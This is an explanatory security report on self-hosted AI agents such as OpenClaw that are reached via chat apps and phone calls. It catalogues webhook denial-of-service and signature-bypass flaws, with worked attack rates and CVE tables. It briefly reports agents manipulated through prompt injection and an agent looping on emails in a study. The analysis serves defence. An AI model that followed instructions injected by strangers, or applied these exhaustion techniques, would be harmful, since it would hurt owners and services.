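# Security of AI agents on messaging apps, and how self-hosted bots can be knocked offline

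## How does a message from a chat app reach an AI agent on someone's own machine?

A self-hosted AI agent is a program that people run on their own computer or on a rented server. A language model reads messages, decides on steps and carries them out with tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. The person who installs, configures and pays for the agent is its operator, or owner. Owners mostly contact the agent from another device, by phoning it or writing to it on WhatsApp, Telegram, Discord or Slack, and it replies in the same place. A process called the gateway runs all the time and connects these services to the agent and its tools. Each connection between the gateway and one messaging or voice service is called a channel.

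This is convenient, but it means that a program with free access to someone's files takes input from apps that strangers can also write to. A stranger might try to manipulate the agent into doing something harmful, stop it from working, or make it so expensive to run that the owner switches it off.

Most of what researchers know about the security of such agents comes from one open-source program, OpenClaw. It came out in November 2025 as Clawdbot, became Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, and has been OpenClaw since January 29 (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026, *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*). It spread quickly. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 330,000 stars (roughly, bookmarks by users) on the code-sharing site GitHub. In February its creator, Peter Steinberger, announced that he was joining OpenAI and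 planned to hand the project to an independent foundation (Willison, 2026). The OpenClaw Foundation released version 2.0 on August 30, 2026 (Bangkila, *OpenClaw 2.0*).

That release contained roughly half of all the code changes the project had accepted, by OpenClaw's count. Several of the main security studies examined the code as it stood between February and April 2026, so some of their findings may concern parts the developers have since rewritten. Researchers have studied alternatives to OpenClaw, such as Hermes Agent (from Nous Research), ZeroClaw and Nanobot, much less.

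### One Telegram message, step by step

When the owner sends the bot a message in Telegram, it goes first to Telegram's servers. They hold it until the bot collects it, for up to 24 hours, according to *Working with Updates & Messages*, a TelegramBots guide for programmers. A gateway that has been down for an hour therefore answers late, but one that has been down for two days never receives messages more than 24 hours old.

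By default, OpenClaw collects Telegram messages by long polling. The gateway requests new messages from Telegram, and if there are none, Telegram keeps the connection open until one arrives. *Long Polling vs. Webhooks*, from grammY, the software library OpenClaw uses for Telegram, explains this in more detail. This step uses a socket, meaning one open network connection and the memory that goes with it.

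According to OpenClaw's *Telegram transports*, the gateway next writes the raw messages to a queue in a database file before it lets polling continue, so that a crash doesn't lose them. Because the queue holds raw messages, a stranger's message seems to take up disk space before any code has checked who sent it. The amount is small, since for each Telegram account the gateway keeps at most 1,000 completed and 1,000 failed entries, for up to 30 days, and deletes the content of the completed ones.

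Then the channel adapter, the code that handles one messaging service, checks the sender against an allowlist of people whose messages the agent accepts. According to OpenClaw's *Telegram*, private messages on Telegram use pairing by default, which means an unknown sender gets a code and stays blocked until the operator approves it. If the sender passes, the adapter works out a session key, a label for the message's conversation, and hands the message to the gateway's command queue, as Suwansathit and colleagues describe. The check's place in the sequence matters a lot because it uses almost no computing resources, while nearly all the later steps use far more.

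The queue has limited space for messages, and OpenClaw's *Command queue* describes its rules. Each session runs one turn at a time, where a turn is all the work of dealing with a message. By default, a second message that arrives during a turn joins that turn if the model can take it at that point, and otherwise it waits. Up to 20 messages can wait per session; beyond that, the gateway drops the oldest and keeps short summaries of them. Up to eight sessions can run at once, or four per processor core if that is more, so a four-core machine can run 16. An attacker might benefit from the rule for retries. When a temporary conflict repeatedly stops the gateway from starting work on a message, the gateway gives up only after eight attempts and 24 hours. Until then the message stays ahead of later ones in the same lane, so one stuck message could hold up a chat for a day.

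When the message's turn comes, the gateway puts together what the model will read. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, this includes OpenClaw's base instructions, descriptions of the agent's skills (installable packages of instructions and scripts), files from the agent's workspace and the conversation history. Model providers measure and bill this text in tokens, units somewhat shorter than a word. A five-word question about a flight can easily reach the model with thousands of tokens of added text.

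The model probably lacks information about the flight, so it requests a tool, such as a web search. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the February 2026 code, the gateway runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, repeating these steps until the task succeeds or fails. So one incoming message can cause many model calls, each carrying more text than the last. Tools also use processor time, memory and disk, and often count against another company's quota. The paper adds that OpenClaw typically runs with the same privileges as the machine's user, and that by default its main session runs outside any sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what tools can reach). A runaway tool can therefore slow down the whole computer.

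Finally, the reply goes back through the adapter to Telegram, and the gateway saves the exchange to disk as part of the history included in the next call. If the gateway crashes after a tool has acted but before the database records the message as done, the agent may repeat the action on restart.

### Who opens the connection

Instead of long polling, a Telegram channel can use a webhook, where the operator gives Telegram a web address on the gateway's server and Telegram sends each new message there. Telegram's *Marvin's Marvellous Guide to All Things Webhook* says that messages then arrive at once and the bot doesn't have to keep asking for them. But Telegram must be able to reach that address over the internet, and so can everyone else unless a firewall admits only Telegram. OpenClaw therefore tells real deliveries from forged ones by checking for a secret that Telegram includes in every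 request. It rejects requests without the secret, but receiving them still uses server resources, and some of OpenClaw's early webhook flaws let forged requests use too much.

Other services use a persistent outbound connection, which the bot opens and both sides keep open. Discord bots usually work this way. OpenClaw has no inbound webhook for Discord, and its *Security trust model* lists reports of missing signature checks on that nonexistent webhook among the findings that the developers close without action.

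A gateway can connect to WhatsApp in two ways. It can join a personal account as a linked device, as a browser does with WhatsApp Web. It then keeps an outbound socket open and reconnects when the socket drops, as OpenClaw describes. It can also use Meta's official interface for businesses. Nous Research supports both methods in Hermes Agent and says the linked account is quick to set up and needs no public address, but WhatsApp doesn't officially support it and there is a small risk that WhatsApp restricts the account. The official interface doesn't carry that risk, but it requires a business account with Meta and a public webhook.

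Of these methods, only webhooks need a public address. With the others, an outsider can reach the agent only by sending it a message through the platform, and the platform's limits on senders apply first. This protection covers only the messaging channel, and the gateway also has a port for the owner's control apps. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, this port accepts connections only from the same machine by default. But an owner may open it to the internet to use it from elsewhere, and then choosing polling over webhooks protects rather little.

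### Work that no message started

An agent can also act when nobody has written to it. OpenClaw's original mechanism for this was the heartbeat. *Agents of Chaos*, a study by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues in which twenty researchers tested a group of OpenClaw agents in February 2026, describes how it worked. Every 30 minutes, the gateway started a turn and prompted the agent to go through a checklist in a file. If nothing needed attention, the agent gave a fixed reply, which the gateway suppressed.

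The owner saw nothing, but the turn still cost money. OpenClaw's documentation from July 2026 has figures: about 100,000 tokens for a heartbeat that carries the full conversation history, against 2,000 to 5,000 for one that starts a fresh session. At 48 heartbeats a day, the first kind comes to 4.8 million tokens daily for an agent with nothing to do. (The gateway skipped the turn if the checklist file existed but was empty.)

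OpenClaw has since made heartbeats part of its general system of scheduled jobs. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, setup now creates a single job called "Proactive check", which runs every 30 minutes in the agent's main conversation when that conversation is idle. The owner can edit it or delete it permanently. Owners can also add other jobs, such as a news summary at seven each morning. The scheduler is part of the gateway process, so jobs stop when the gateway stops. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, the scheduler runs up to eight jobs at once, or up to 16 if at least 1 GiB of memory is free, and by default it cuts off a separate agent job after 60 minutes. In Hermes Agent, heartbeats run inside the current conversation, while each scheduled job starts in a fresh one, according to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*.

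Strangers can still reach an agent that ignores their chat messages if it runs scheduled jobs. A job that checks the inbox reads whatever strangers have sent there, with no chat message or pairing code involved. Scheduled jobs can also go wrong without an attacker. When Shapira and colleagues told an agent to check its email and respond where appropriate, it answered the same emails repeatedly because nobody had told it when to stop. They were also surprised to find that the agents rarely set up scheduled jobs unless the owner asked. At least in early 2026, owners had configured most of this unprompted activity.

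### Who is trusted

The sender check decides who can message the agent, but by design it does much less to separate approved senders from one another. OpenClaw's trust model supports one trust boundary per gateway, so each gateway should serve either one person or a team whose members trust each other. Anyone who can message an agent with tools shares its power to use them. If the agent can delete the owner's files, then in principle so can any colleague the owner has allowed to message it.

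Some defaults follow from this. An agent outside a sandbox can read the sessions of every other agent on the gateway, including other users' conversations. Commands on the host machine run without approval. The session key directs messages to the right conversation but doesn't prove anyone's identity. A second message can steer a turn already under way, so one approved user can influence actions that run with another's permissions. OpenClaw documents this behavior and lets the operator turn it off. People who don't trust each other need separate gateways, ideally on separate machines.

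OpenClaw's developers don't count it as a vulnerability when prompt injection (text that the model wrongly treats as an instruction) makes the agent misbehave, unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. One could object that this just defines problems away, and the distinction may matter little to an owner whose files have gone. But the developers openly acknowledge the danger. They say most failures amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked", and they advise restricting who can message the bot and what the agent can access, on the assumption that people can manipulate the model.

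Shapira and colleagues put their agents on Discord servers with people other than the owners and gave the agents unrestricted command-line access, a setup they acknowledge went against OpenClaw's recommendations. Their results are therefore good evidence of what happens when an owner ignores the trust model, but weaker evidence about a bot that answers only to its owner.

### What an attacker can exhaust

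Denial of service means making a system unavailable, or too slow to use, by exhausting something it needs. For an ordinary website, that is usually the server's capacity. The route of the Telegram message shows that a self-hosted agent needs more than server capacity, which gives an attacker four targets.

The server, like any other, depends on sockets, memory, processor time and disk. An attack on it may not involve the language model. For instance, Eykholt and colleagues found a denial-of-service flaw in OpenClaw caused by leaking containers, the isolated environments in which sandboxed tools run.

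A session handles one turn at a time, so the agent's time is a separate resource. A long, pointless task can block a conversation while the server is nearly idle, and a monitoring tool that only checks whether the gateway is up will report no problem.

An attacker can also run up the owner's bill by making the agent do needless metered computation. This is called denial of wallet, and it can succeed even while the agent answers everyone promptly. A spending limit caps the loss, but the attacker can then take the agent offline by using up the limit.

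The last target is the outside services the agent needs, chiefly the messaging platform and the model provider. Either can cut off a bot even when its own machine is working properly. An attacker may not need to touch that machine if they can get the owner's WhatsApp account restricted or use up the provider's request limit.

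## How can a stranger exhaust the server before the bot checks who is calling?

Anyone who finds a webhook's address can send requests to it, and the gateway has to do some work on each one to check whether it comes from the messaging platform. Pre-authentication work is the memory, time and computation that a server spends on a request before it has checked the sender. A stranger can make the server do this work without a password, an account on the platform or a place on the allowlist. This hardly matters if each request takes very little work, but if it takes a lot, the stranger can slow the gateway down or crash it.

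Between February and April 2026, OpenClaw's developers published a series of advisories (notices of software flaws) on this problem. In most of the cases they described, the gateway read an entire request before checking who had sent it. These flaws don't involve the language model, and ordinary web servers have had similar ones for decades. But one gateway process runs all of an owner's channels and scheduled jobs, so a stranger can knock an agent offline through a forgotten LINE webhook even if its owner talks to it only on Discord.

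### One forged request, step by step

A web request arrives in two parts. First come the headers, short lines that give details such as the content's format and often include a password or token. The body follows with the message itself, usually in JSON, a text format for structured data. A server can therefore reject a request based on its headers before reading any of the body.

Telegram sends its secret in a header, so a server can check it before reading the body of a request. OpenClaw up to version 2026.3.12 read the body first, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw Telegram webhook request bodies were read before secret validation* (2026). The handler (the code that deals with requests to one address) read the whole body into memory, up to a size limit, then parsed the JSON, turning the text into data the program could use. It compared the secret in the header with the one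 the owner had configured only after both steps. The server therefore rejected a forged request only after doing nearly as much work as it did to receive a real message.

An attacker can send a huge request body, which fills the server's memory and crashes the gateway if memory runs out. An attacker can also send a body very slowly, perhaps a byte a second, so that the server has to keep the connection open. Slow uploads use hardly any memory, but they take up sockets and count toward any limit on simultaneous requests. Even a body that arrives quickly and stays under the size limit can tie up the server with parsing. OpenClaw runs on Node.js, which normally runs a program's JavaScript on a single thread, so everything else waits while it parses. Parsing a megabyte usually takes only milliseconds, so an attacker would need a steady stream of such requests to slow the gateway noticeably.

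No single limit prevents all of this. A size limit doesn't stop slow uploads, which may contain only a few bytes, and a time limit doesn't stop someone with a fast connection from sending hundreds of megabytes before the time runs out.

### Why the check can't always come first

Version 2026.3.13 fixed the Telegram handler by making it check the secret in the header before reading the body. If the secret is wrong, the handler returns an error without reading the body.

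LINE, a messaging app widely used in Japan, instead signs each delivery with a key it shares with the owner. It runs the key and the body through a function called an HMAC and sends the result, the signature, in a header. The gateway repeats the calculation on the body it received and compares the two results. This protects better than a plain secret because it also shows that nobody altered the message on the way. But the gateway needs the whole body to finish the calculation, so a forger can attach any made-up signature and the gateway must still read the entire request before rejecting it. The only remedy is to limit how much the server reads, and for how long, before it has checked the signature. OpenClaw tightened these limits for LINE in March 2026 and explains why in its documentation.

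Even when the server has to read the whole request body to check its signature, it can put off parsing the JSON until the check passes, because an HMAC covers the raw bytes. This saves computation, but not memory or waiting time.

Google Chat requests ordinarily carry a token in a header, but those from Google Workspace Add-ons can carry it in the body, and one handler has to accept both. OpenClaw's old handler read and parsed the body before checking the token, even when the token was in the header, presumably because this was the simplest way to serve both formats. The repaired handler checks a header token before reading the body. If the header has no token, it reads the body under a stricter limit. An attacker can leave the header out, so the server still depends on that limit.

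Some platforms also supply software kits that do several of these steps internally. The kit for Feishu, a Chinese workplace app known elsewhere as Lark, used to check the signature for OpenClaw. Gateway developers can't easily change the order of steps inside someone else's kit, but they can put a guard in front of it that cuts off requests that are too large or arrive too slowly, or check the signature themselves before passing the request to the kit.

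### From February to April 2026

The first of these advisories, GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw affected by denial of service via unbounded webhook request body buffering* (February 18, 2026), reports that several handlers collected request bodies without any consistent limit on size or time. The developers wrote one shared function that stops reading at a limit and used it in eight places, including the handlers for LINE, Google Chat, Zalo (a Vietnamese messaging app) and BlueBubbles (a bridge to Apple's iMessage). They also put guards in front of the kits for Slack, Telegram and Feishu, and set a separate size limit for Microsoft Teams. OpenClaw now returns one standard error for requests that are too large and another for requests that are too slow.

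This limited the resources a single request could use, but the order of the steps stayed the same. The BlueBubbles and Google Chat handlers still read up to 1 MB from anyone, for up to 30 seconds. The BlueBubbles handler checked the password almost last, after parsing the message and sorting it by type. It returned "ok" even to strangers if their message was of a type it ignored.

A second February advisory concerned media files. Programs often send images and recordings as base64, which represents binary data as text, using four characters for every three bytes. OpenClaw could decode this text into memory before checking whether the resulting file was too big. A 400 MB text would produce a 300 MB file, with both in memory at once. OpenClaw could easily have checked the size first, because it can be calculated from the length of the text. By default, strangers couldn't exploit this flaw,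 because the gateway accepts connections only from its own machine and requires a login. The GitHub Advisory Database therefore lists it as a local problem, but a more serious one for owners who expose the gateway to the internet or weaken the login.

According to *Unbounded Memory Growth in Zalo Webhook via Query String Key Churn*, by the security company VulnCheck, which catalogs software flaws, the Zalo handler stored a new key in memory whenever a request came with a new query string (the part of a web address after the question mark). Anyone could add keys by changing the string each time, and limiting the size of request bodies would not have prevented it. Unlike a large body, which takes up memory only until the server has dealt with it, these keys piled up. If each took 200 bytes, five million requests would fill a gigabyte. That is a lot of requests, but they can be tiny and the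 attacker can spread them over days.

In early March the developers began to fix the order in which handlers read and check requests. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw has pre-auth webhook body parsing that can enable unauthenticated slow-request DoS* (2026) covers BlueBubbles and Google Chat, where a stranger could keep the parser busy with slow or oversized bodies. After the fix, BlueBubbles checks the password before it reads the body. Handlers that still have to read the body first are limited to 64 KB and five seconds. The developers also limited how many requests a handler works on at once. In BlueBubbles, this limit applies separately to each network address, so one attacker can't use up everyone's share. Behind a proxy, though, every request may seem to come from the proxy's address, in which case all callers share one limit. According to OpenClaw's release notes, the same release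 put limits on Synology Chat, which had also waited for slow bodies before checking the token.

The Telegram fix followed in mid-March. OpenClaw's developers accepted this report under their trust model because only the secret distinguishes Telegram's requests from anyone else's. GitLab's *OpenClaw has a Telegram webhook request forgery* (2026) notes that OpenClaw uses a Telegram webhook only if the owner configures an address for it, so relatively few owners may have been at risk.

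Three more handlers had similar problems. VulnCheck's *Unauthenticated Resource Exhaustion via Voice Call Webhook* reports that the webhook for phone calls also stored bodies before checking signatures. Feishu needed two repairs within days. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw has incomplete Fix for CVE-2026-32011* reports that the early-March repair missed Feishu, which still accepted 1 MB over 30 seconds from anyone. The next release tested, 2026.3.24, no longer had the old limits but still parsed the JSON before checking the signature. The GitHub Advisory Database's solution is to read the raw body, check the signature, and then parse. VulnCheck's *Resource Exhaustion via Unauthenticated MS Teams Webhook Body Parsing* (2026) reports that the Microsoft Teams handler parsed the body before checking a signed token. Microsoft sends that token in a header, so the check could have come first,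 as with Telegram.

The base64 problem returned on April 9. According to an entry in the GitHub Advisory Database, the developers had fixed some of the media-decoding code in February, but several other parts still allocated memory before checking the size.

The table gives the versions each flaw affects. Scores use CVSS 4.0, a 0-to-10 scale of technical severity. Each CVE number identifies one publicly listed flaw.

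| Flaw | CVE number | Affected versions | Score | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most webhooks: no consistent limits on bodies | CVE-2026-28478 | before 2026.2.13 | 8.7 | VulnCheck |
| Base64 media decoded before the size check | CVE-2026-29612 | before 2026.2.14 | "moderate" | GitHub Advisory Database |
| Zalo: keys pile up in memory | CVE-2026-28461 | before 2026.3.1 | 8.7 | VulnCheck |
| BlueBubbles and Google Chat: slow requests | CVE-2026-32011 | before 2026.3.2 | 8.7 | VulnCheck |
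| Telegram: body read before the secret check | CVE-2026-32980 | before 2026.3.13 | 8.7 | VulnCheck |
| Feishu: old limits still in place | CVE-2026-35665 | before 2026.3.24 | 6.9 | GitHub Advisory Database |
| Feishu: parsing before the signature check | CVE-2026-35640 | before 2026.3.25 | 6.9 | VulnCheck |
| Microsoft Teams: parsing before the token check | CVE-2026-41405 | before 2026.3.31 | 8.7 | VulnCheck |
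| Base64 media: further code without a size check | CVE-2026-42420 | before 2026.4.8 | 5.1 | GitHub Advisory Database |

GitHub scores the BlueBubbles and Google Chat flaw at only 6.9 because it rates the loss of availability as low, while VulnCheck rates it as high.

The version numbers in the advisories aren't always reliable. The text of the first advisory implies that 2026.2.12 is safe, but the attached database entry lists 2026.2.13 as the first repaired release. For the Feishu parsing flaw, the text gives 2026.3.25 but the database entry gives 2026.3.28, and OSV, a public database of software flaws, doesn't list a 2026.3.25 release. In both cases an owner should trust the later number. Anyone who installed the program under its old name, Clawdbot, has to switch to the OpenClaw package to fix the February base64 flaw, because the developers don't plan a repaired version of the old package.

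### Why the same mistake kept turning up

OpenClaw's design partly explains how this can happen. Suwansathit and colleagues counted 15 channel adapters, each with its own code for verifying webhooks. They found the same pattern throughout the program, with each piece of code handling trust separately instead of relying on a common boundary. Fixing one adapter therefore doesn't fix the others.

The shared function from February made the reading safer but didn't solve this problem. The Telegram handler already used a function that reads with a limit, but it did so before checking who was calling.

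The mistake is also hard to notice because real messages get through and forged ones fail, whichever step comes first. A test that sends a wrong password and checks for a rejection will pass either way. To catch the error, a test has to check that the handler left the body unread. OpenClaw's developers wrote such a test for BlueBubbles in March. It sends a wrong password and confirms that the handler never starts listening for the body.

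The March release also added automatic source code checks meant to keep the pattern from coming back. The Telegram, Feishu, Teams and telephone flaws all became known later. The databases list every earlier version as affected, so these were probably old mistakes that the checks missed, although such a listing can also mean that nobody traced when a flaw began. If they were old, researchers were finding existing instances of the pattern one handler at a time.

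According to the report on the incomplete Feishu repair, the developers missed this handler because it sits in a plugin folder, outside the core code. That can't fully explain the omission, because the March repair did reach the BlueBubbles and Google Chat handlers, which use the same plugin toolkit and so seem to be plugins too.

Programmers make the same mistake in software unrelated to AI. GitLab's *In monetr, unauthenticated Stripe webhook reads attacker-sized request bodies before signature validation* (2026) reports that monetr, a personal finance program, used to load whole payment notifications into memory before checking their signature. GitLab's *aiosend* (2026) reports that a Python library of that name parsed the full body before making that check. OpenClaw may stand out mainly because it has so many webhooks and because so many people were looking for flaws in it.

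### How much a limit helps

Suppose a server has 1 GB of free memory, or 1,000 MB. Without a limit on size, ten requests with bodies of 100 MB fill it completely, and the attacker needs nothing more than a decent connection. Now suppose the server accepts at most 1 MB per body and works on at most 100 requests at once. The bodies can then take up no more than

100 × 1 MB = 100 MB,

a tenth of the free memory. (Parsed data needs extra space, so the real figure would be higher.) Both limits are necessary. With only the first, a thousand simultaneous requests would fill the memory again. With OpenClaw's newer limit of 64 KB, 100 requests come to only 6.4 MB.

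But the limit of 100 requests is itself something an attacker can use up. If the server waits up to 30 seconds for a body, each slow request occupies one of the 100 slots for 30 seconds. To keep them all full, the attacker needs

100 ÷ 30 ≈ 3.3 new requests per second.

The server then has no free slot for most real messages, even though it has plenty of memory left. If the stranger sends one byte a second on each connection, the request bodies total 100 bytes a second, which almost any internet connection can handle.

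A shorter wait helps in proportion. With five seconds, the attacker needs 100 ÷ 5 = 20 requests per second, six times as many, but one computer can still easily send that. Checking a secret in the header first helps far more. If the server needs a hundredth of a second to reject a forgery, the attacker has to send 10,000 requests per second to keep 100 slots full, which is an ordinary flood of traffic that any website might face. So the order of the steps matters more than the exact limits for Telegram, BlueBubbles and Teams. For LINE and Feishu, the signature depends on the body, so the server has to rely on the limits.

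The Feishu handler was limited to 120 requests a minute, or two per second. With a 30-second timeout, an attacker who stayed under that limit could keep about 60 connections open on average. With a five-second timeout, it would be about ten. The report on Feishu estimates that around 50 slow connections would stop the server from accepting more, and that they could take up 50 MB of memory, or 1 MB each. The memory figure doesn't fit the slow attack the report describes, because a connection that sends one byte a second delivers only 30 bytes in 30 seconds.

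The report's estimate of 50 connections is doubtful as well. In the test, the researcher opened ten slow connections to a small stand-in server with the same time limit as Feishu's handler. All ten stayed open for the full 15 seconds of the test, while a version with a five-second limit closed them on time. The test didn't show that real messages failed to get through. The flaw was real, but Node.js sets no low limit on connections by default, so a successful attack might have needed many more than 50.

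Telegram keeps messages it cannot deliver to a blocked webhook, so a short attack would only delay them. Other platforms may stop retrying sooner.

### A rate limit in the wrong place

Hermes Agent's Feishu webhook also had a related flaw, involving a rate limit instead of memory. *NousResearch hermes-agent <= v2026.4.30 Uncontrolled Resource Consumption* (Eric-j, 2026) reports that the program counted each request against a shared allowance before it checked the signature. Requests without a valid signature used up the allowance, and Hermes then refused real messages from Feishu. An attacker would need only enough requests to reach the limit, not large bodies or slow connections.

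It seems better to keep the rate limit before the signature check, but give each network address its own allowance and count verified messages separately. A limit placed after the check would not protect the check itself, which for Feishu requires reading the whole request body.

GitLab's *hermes-agent has an Uncontrolled Resource Consumption issue* (2026) rates the flaw 5.3 on an older version of the CVSS scale and, as of August 12, listed no fix for any version up to 0.19.0. It reports that Nous Research hadn't responded to the person who found the flaw, but it links to a proposed code change, so a fix may have been under way. There don't seem to be comparable findings on ZeroClaw and Nanobot, probably more because few people have looked than because of the quality of the code.

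### Whether anyone has attacked bots this way

There seems to be no public record of a real attack that used any of these flaws. VulnCheck's CVE record for the Zalo flaw includes a March 19, 2026 assessment that lists exploitation as "none". Cybersecurity Help's *Resource exhaustion in OpenClaw* (2026) found no public exploit, as of May 4, for the missing limits that OpenClaw repaired in February. However, CVEFeed lists a demonstration for the Zalo flaw, and the people who reported the Feishu and Hermes flaws published their own, so an attacker who finds an outdated bot wouldn't have to work out the method alone.

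As of December 2026, the April base64 flaw appears to be the latest published OpenClaw case of this kind. The repairs may have worked, but version 2.0 changed a lot of code in August, and researchers may not have checked the new handlers as thoroughly as they checked the old ones in the spring.

It's hard to know how much the lack of reported attacks means. An attacked bot would slow down or crash, and most owners would blame a bug and restart it. A home user is unlikely to keep the connection logs that would reveal the attack. On the other hand, a stranger gains little by taking one person's assistant offline, and has to find the webhook's address first. A business that answers customers through its bot is a more plausible target, since an outage costs it money and a competitor or extortionist might profit.

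## What changes when the agent also answers phone calls?

OpenClaw answers phone calls through a plugin that is off by default and, like the chat channels, runs inside the gateway process. OpenClaw's *Voice call plugin* lists Twilio, Telnyx and Plivo as supported providers (companies that connect phone numbers to software). All three need a webhook they can reach over the internet, so an owner who has avoided public addresses by polling Telegram has to open one for phone calls.

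### One call, step by step

Suppose a customer dials a number that the owner rents from Twilio. Twilio sends the gateway a webhook request containing the caller's number, the number dialed and a call ID. The plugin checks that the request came from Twilio and compares the caller's number with the allowlist. It also looks up which agent and greeting go with the number dialed.

Twilio then opens a second connection to the gateway for live audio, a WebSocket, which stays open so that both sides can send data at any time. The first message, called the start frame, identifies the call, and the audio follows in small pieces until someone hangs up. The gateway forwards the audio to a speech recognition service. By default, OpenAI's service ends the caller's turn after 0.8 seconds of silence. The agent's model writes a reply, and a speech synthesis service turns it into audio for the caller.

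The owner can instead choose a realtime model from Google or OpenAI that takes in and produces speech directly. The model can handle small talk alone and consult the full agent when a question needs tools or current information.

A text message occupies the gateway for seconds, and nothing has to run between messages. A call ties up a phone line, an audio connection and a recognition session until it ends, even if the caller has walked away without hanging up. It needs little bandwidth, since telephone audio typically takes 8,000 bytes a second in each direction, or 2.4 MB each way for a five-minute call. A gateway that takes ten seconds longer than usual to respond is still usable on Telegram, but many callers would hang up.

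### Connections accepted too early

Until version 2026.3.22, the voice webhook read request bodies before checking signatures, as the chat webhooks did. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-30542 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026), the repaired handler first looks for the signature headers and rejects a request that lacks them without reading its body. If the headers are present, it applies the same limits on size, time and simultaneous requests as the repaired chat webhooks. Positive Technologies rates the possible loss of availability as high and VulnCheck rates it as low, yet VulnCheck's overall score is slightly higher, 6.9 against 6.6. The lower score also factors in the absence of reported attacks.

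The audio connection had a separate flaw before version 2026.2.22. The gateway accepted any WebSocket connection to the audio address and checked whether it belonged to a real call only when the start frame arrived. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25126 · Npm · @Openclaw/Voice-Call+1* (2026), a stranger could open connections and leave them open without sending anything. OpenClaw's *fix(voice-call): harden media stream pre-start websocket handling* introduced a five-second deadline for the start frame. At most 32 connections can wait for a start frame at once, with no more than four from one network address, and the gateway allows 128 audio connections in total.

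An attacker can still try to fill the 32 waiting places. At four per address this takes eight addresses, and because each place becomes free after five seconds, the attacker needs

32 ÷ 5 = 6.4 new connections per second.

Behind a tunnel or proxy, one attacker might be enough to disrupt calls. The February code counts connections by network address, so, as with BlueBubbles, everyone who comes through the proxy, including Twilio, shares one limit, which here is four slots. A stranger could keep these slots nearly full by opening a connection every 1.25 seconds, leaving most new calls without sound. This is an untested inference from the code, and later versions may count connections differently.

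The fix limited the number of connections and the waiting time, but not message size. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.3.31* reports that the gateway still parsed oversized frames before validating the start of the stream. The connection for realtime models later turned out to accept oversized frames too. The GitHub Advisory Database lists only version 2026.4.9 as affected, so this was probably a mistake in new code, which the developers corrected in the next release.

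### How providers sign requests

Like LINE, Twilio signs its requests with an HMAC, but Twilio's signature covers the webhook's URL as well as the request's parameters, according to its *Secure webhooks*. A firewall can't easily replace this check, because Twilio has no fixed range of IP addresses to let through.

The gateway therefore needs the exact address Twilio used. This is difficult behind a tunnel such as ngrok, which gives the gateway on a home computer a public address and forwards requests to it through a small program on the same computer. The gateway receives the request at its own local address, calculates the signature from that address, and rejects a genuine call.

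OpenClaw had an option to get around this on ngrok's free plan. When it was on, the gateway accepted requests with a wrong signature if they came from the same machine. The developers presumably considered local requests safe, but ngrok delivers every request locally, so anyone who found the public address could send fake call events. OSV's *GHSA-c37p-4qqg-3p76* (2026) notes that the owner had to turn the option on, and that people typically used such an address during development.

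The old code included an automated test confirming that the gateway accepted a wrong signature in this situation. OpenClaw's *fix(voice-call): require Twilio signature in ngrok loopback mode* reversed the test. The option now only lets the gateway take the public address from headers that the tunnel adds, and the signature must still match. The plugin's documentation still described the old behavior after the fix, so an owner who reads it may think the option is more dangerous than it is.

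GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) reports that the BlueBubbles handler also accepted any request from its own machine without a password, which let in outsiders whenever a proxy stood in front of the gateway. Senders can also write the headers that proxies normally add. According to VulnCheck's *OpenClaw voice-call < 2026.2.3*, attackers could forge call events this way if the gateway trusted those headers. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-22430 · Npm · @Clawdbot/Voice-Call+1* recommends ignoring the headers unless the owner has explicitly listed them as trusted. Owners who can't update should have the proxy remove any of these headers that arrive from outside.

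Telnyx signs its requests with a private key, and the gateway checks the signatures with the matching public key, as Telnyx's *Ruby SDK webhooks* explains. Someone who steals the public key from the owner's server can't use it to forge a signature. But according to NVD's *CVE-2026-26319 Detail*, OpenClaw up to version 2026.2.13 could accept unsigned requests if the owner hadn't entered a public key. This seems worse than the Twilio flaw, because the owner only had to leave out a setting. Calls would presumably still have worked, so the owner would have had no reason to notice. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* credits the security company Endor Labs with finding the Telnyx flaw. The plugin now requires the key unless the owner deliberately turns verification off.

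Someone who obtains a copy of a validly signed request can also send it again, because the signature doesn't prove that the request is new. OpenClaw checked event IDs to catch duplicates, but VulnCheck's *openclaw twilio webhook replay bypass via randomized event id normalization* reports that OpenClaw generated a new random ID each time it parsed an event, so every copy looked new. Version 2026.2.23 fixed this.

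### Why caller ID is weak evidence

Twilio's signature proves that Twilio reported a call from a certain number, but not that the caller owns that number. The phone network largely passes on whatever number the calling side supplies, and some internet phone services let customers enter any number. OpenClaw describes its allowlist for calls as a "low-assurance caller-ID screen". The allowlist keeps out strangers who call at random, but not someone who knows the owner's number and fakes it.

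By default, the plugin keeps one conversation per phone number so that repeat callers don't have to start again. Someone who fakes the owner's number would presumably continue the owner's conversation. The owner can instead give every call a new session. For realtime calls, a read-only setting limits the agent's tools, which would prevent a false caller from deleting anything. The agent could still read files and search its memory, so the caller could hear private information.

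In early versions, an anonymous caller could reach the agent and its tools without faking a number. According to Fort, in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, the allowlist check accepted calls without a caller ID and compared only the ends of numbers. These may have been the same mistake, since a blank caller ID would match the end of any number. GitLab's *CVE-2026-28446* (2026) adds that pairing failed in the same way. OSV's *CVE-2026-28446* (2026) implies that version 2026.2.1 is safe, but GitLab attributes the fix to 2026.2.2, which is the safer version to rely on.

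Version 2026.4.10 was the first to include all the fixes in this table. The 9.8 score uses an older version of the CVSS scale than most of the others, and the 7.5 probably does too.

| Flaw | Repaired in | Score | Source of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous callers pass the allowlist | 2026.2.2 | 9.8 | OSV |
| Forged proxy headers defeat verification | 2026.2.3 | 8.2 | VulnCheck |
| Telnyx: no check without a public key | 2026.2.14 | 7.5 | Infosecurity Magazine |
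| Twilio: exception for local requests | 2026.2.14 | 6.3 | OSV |
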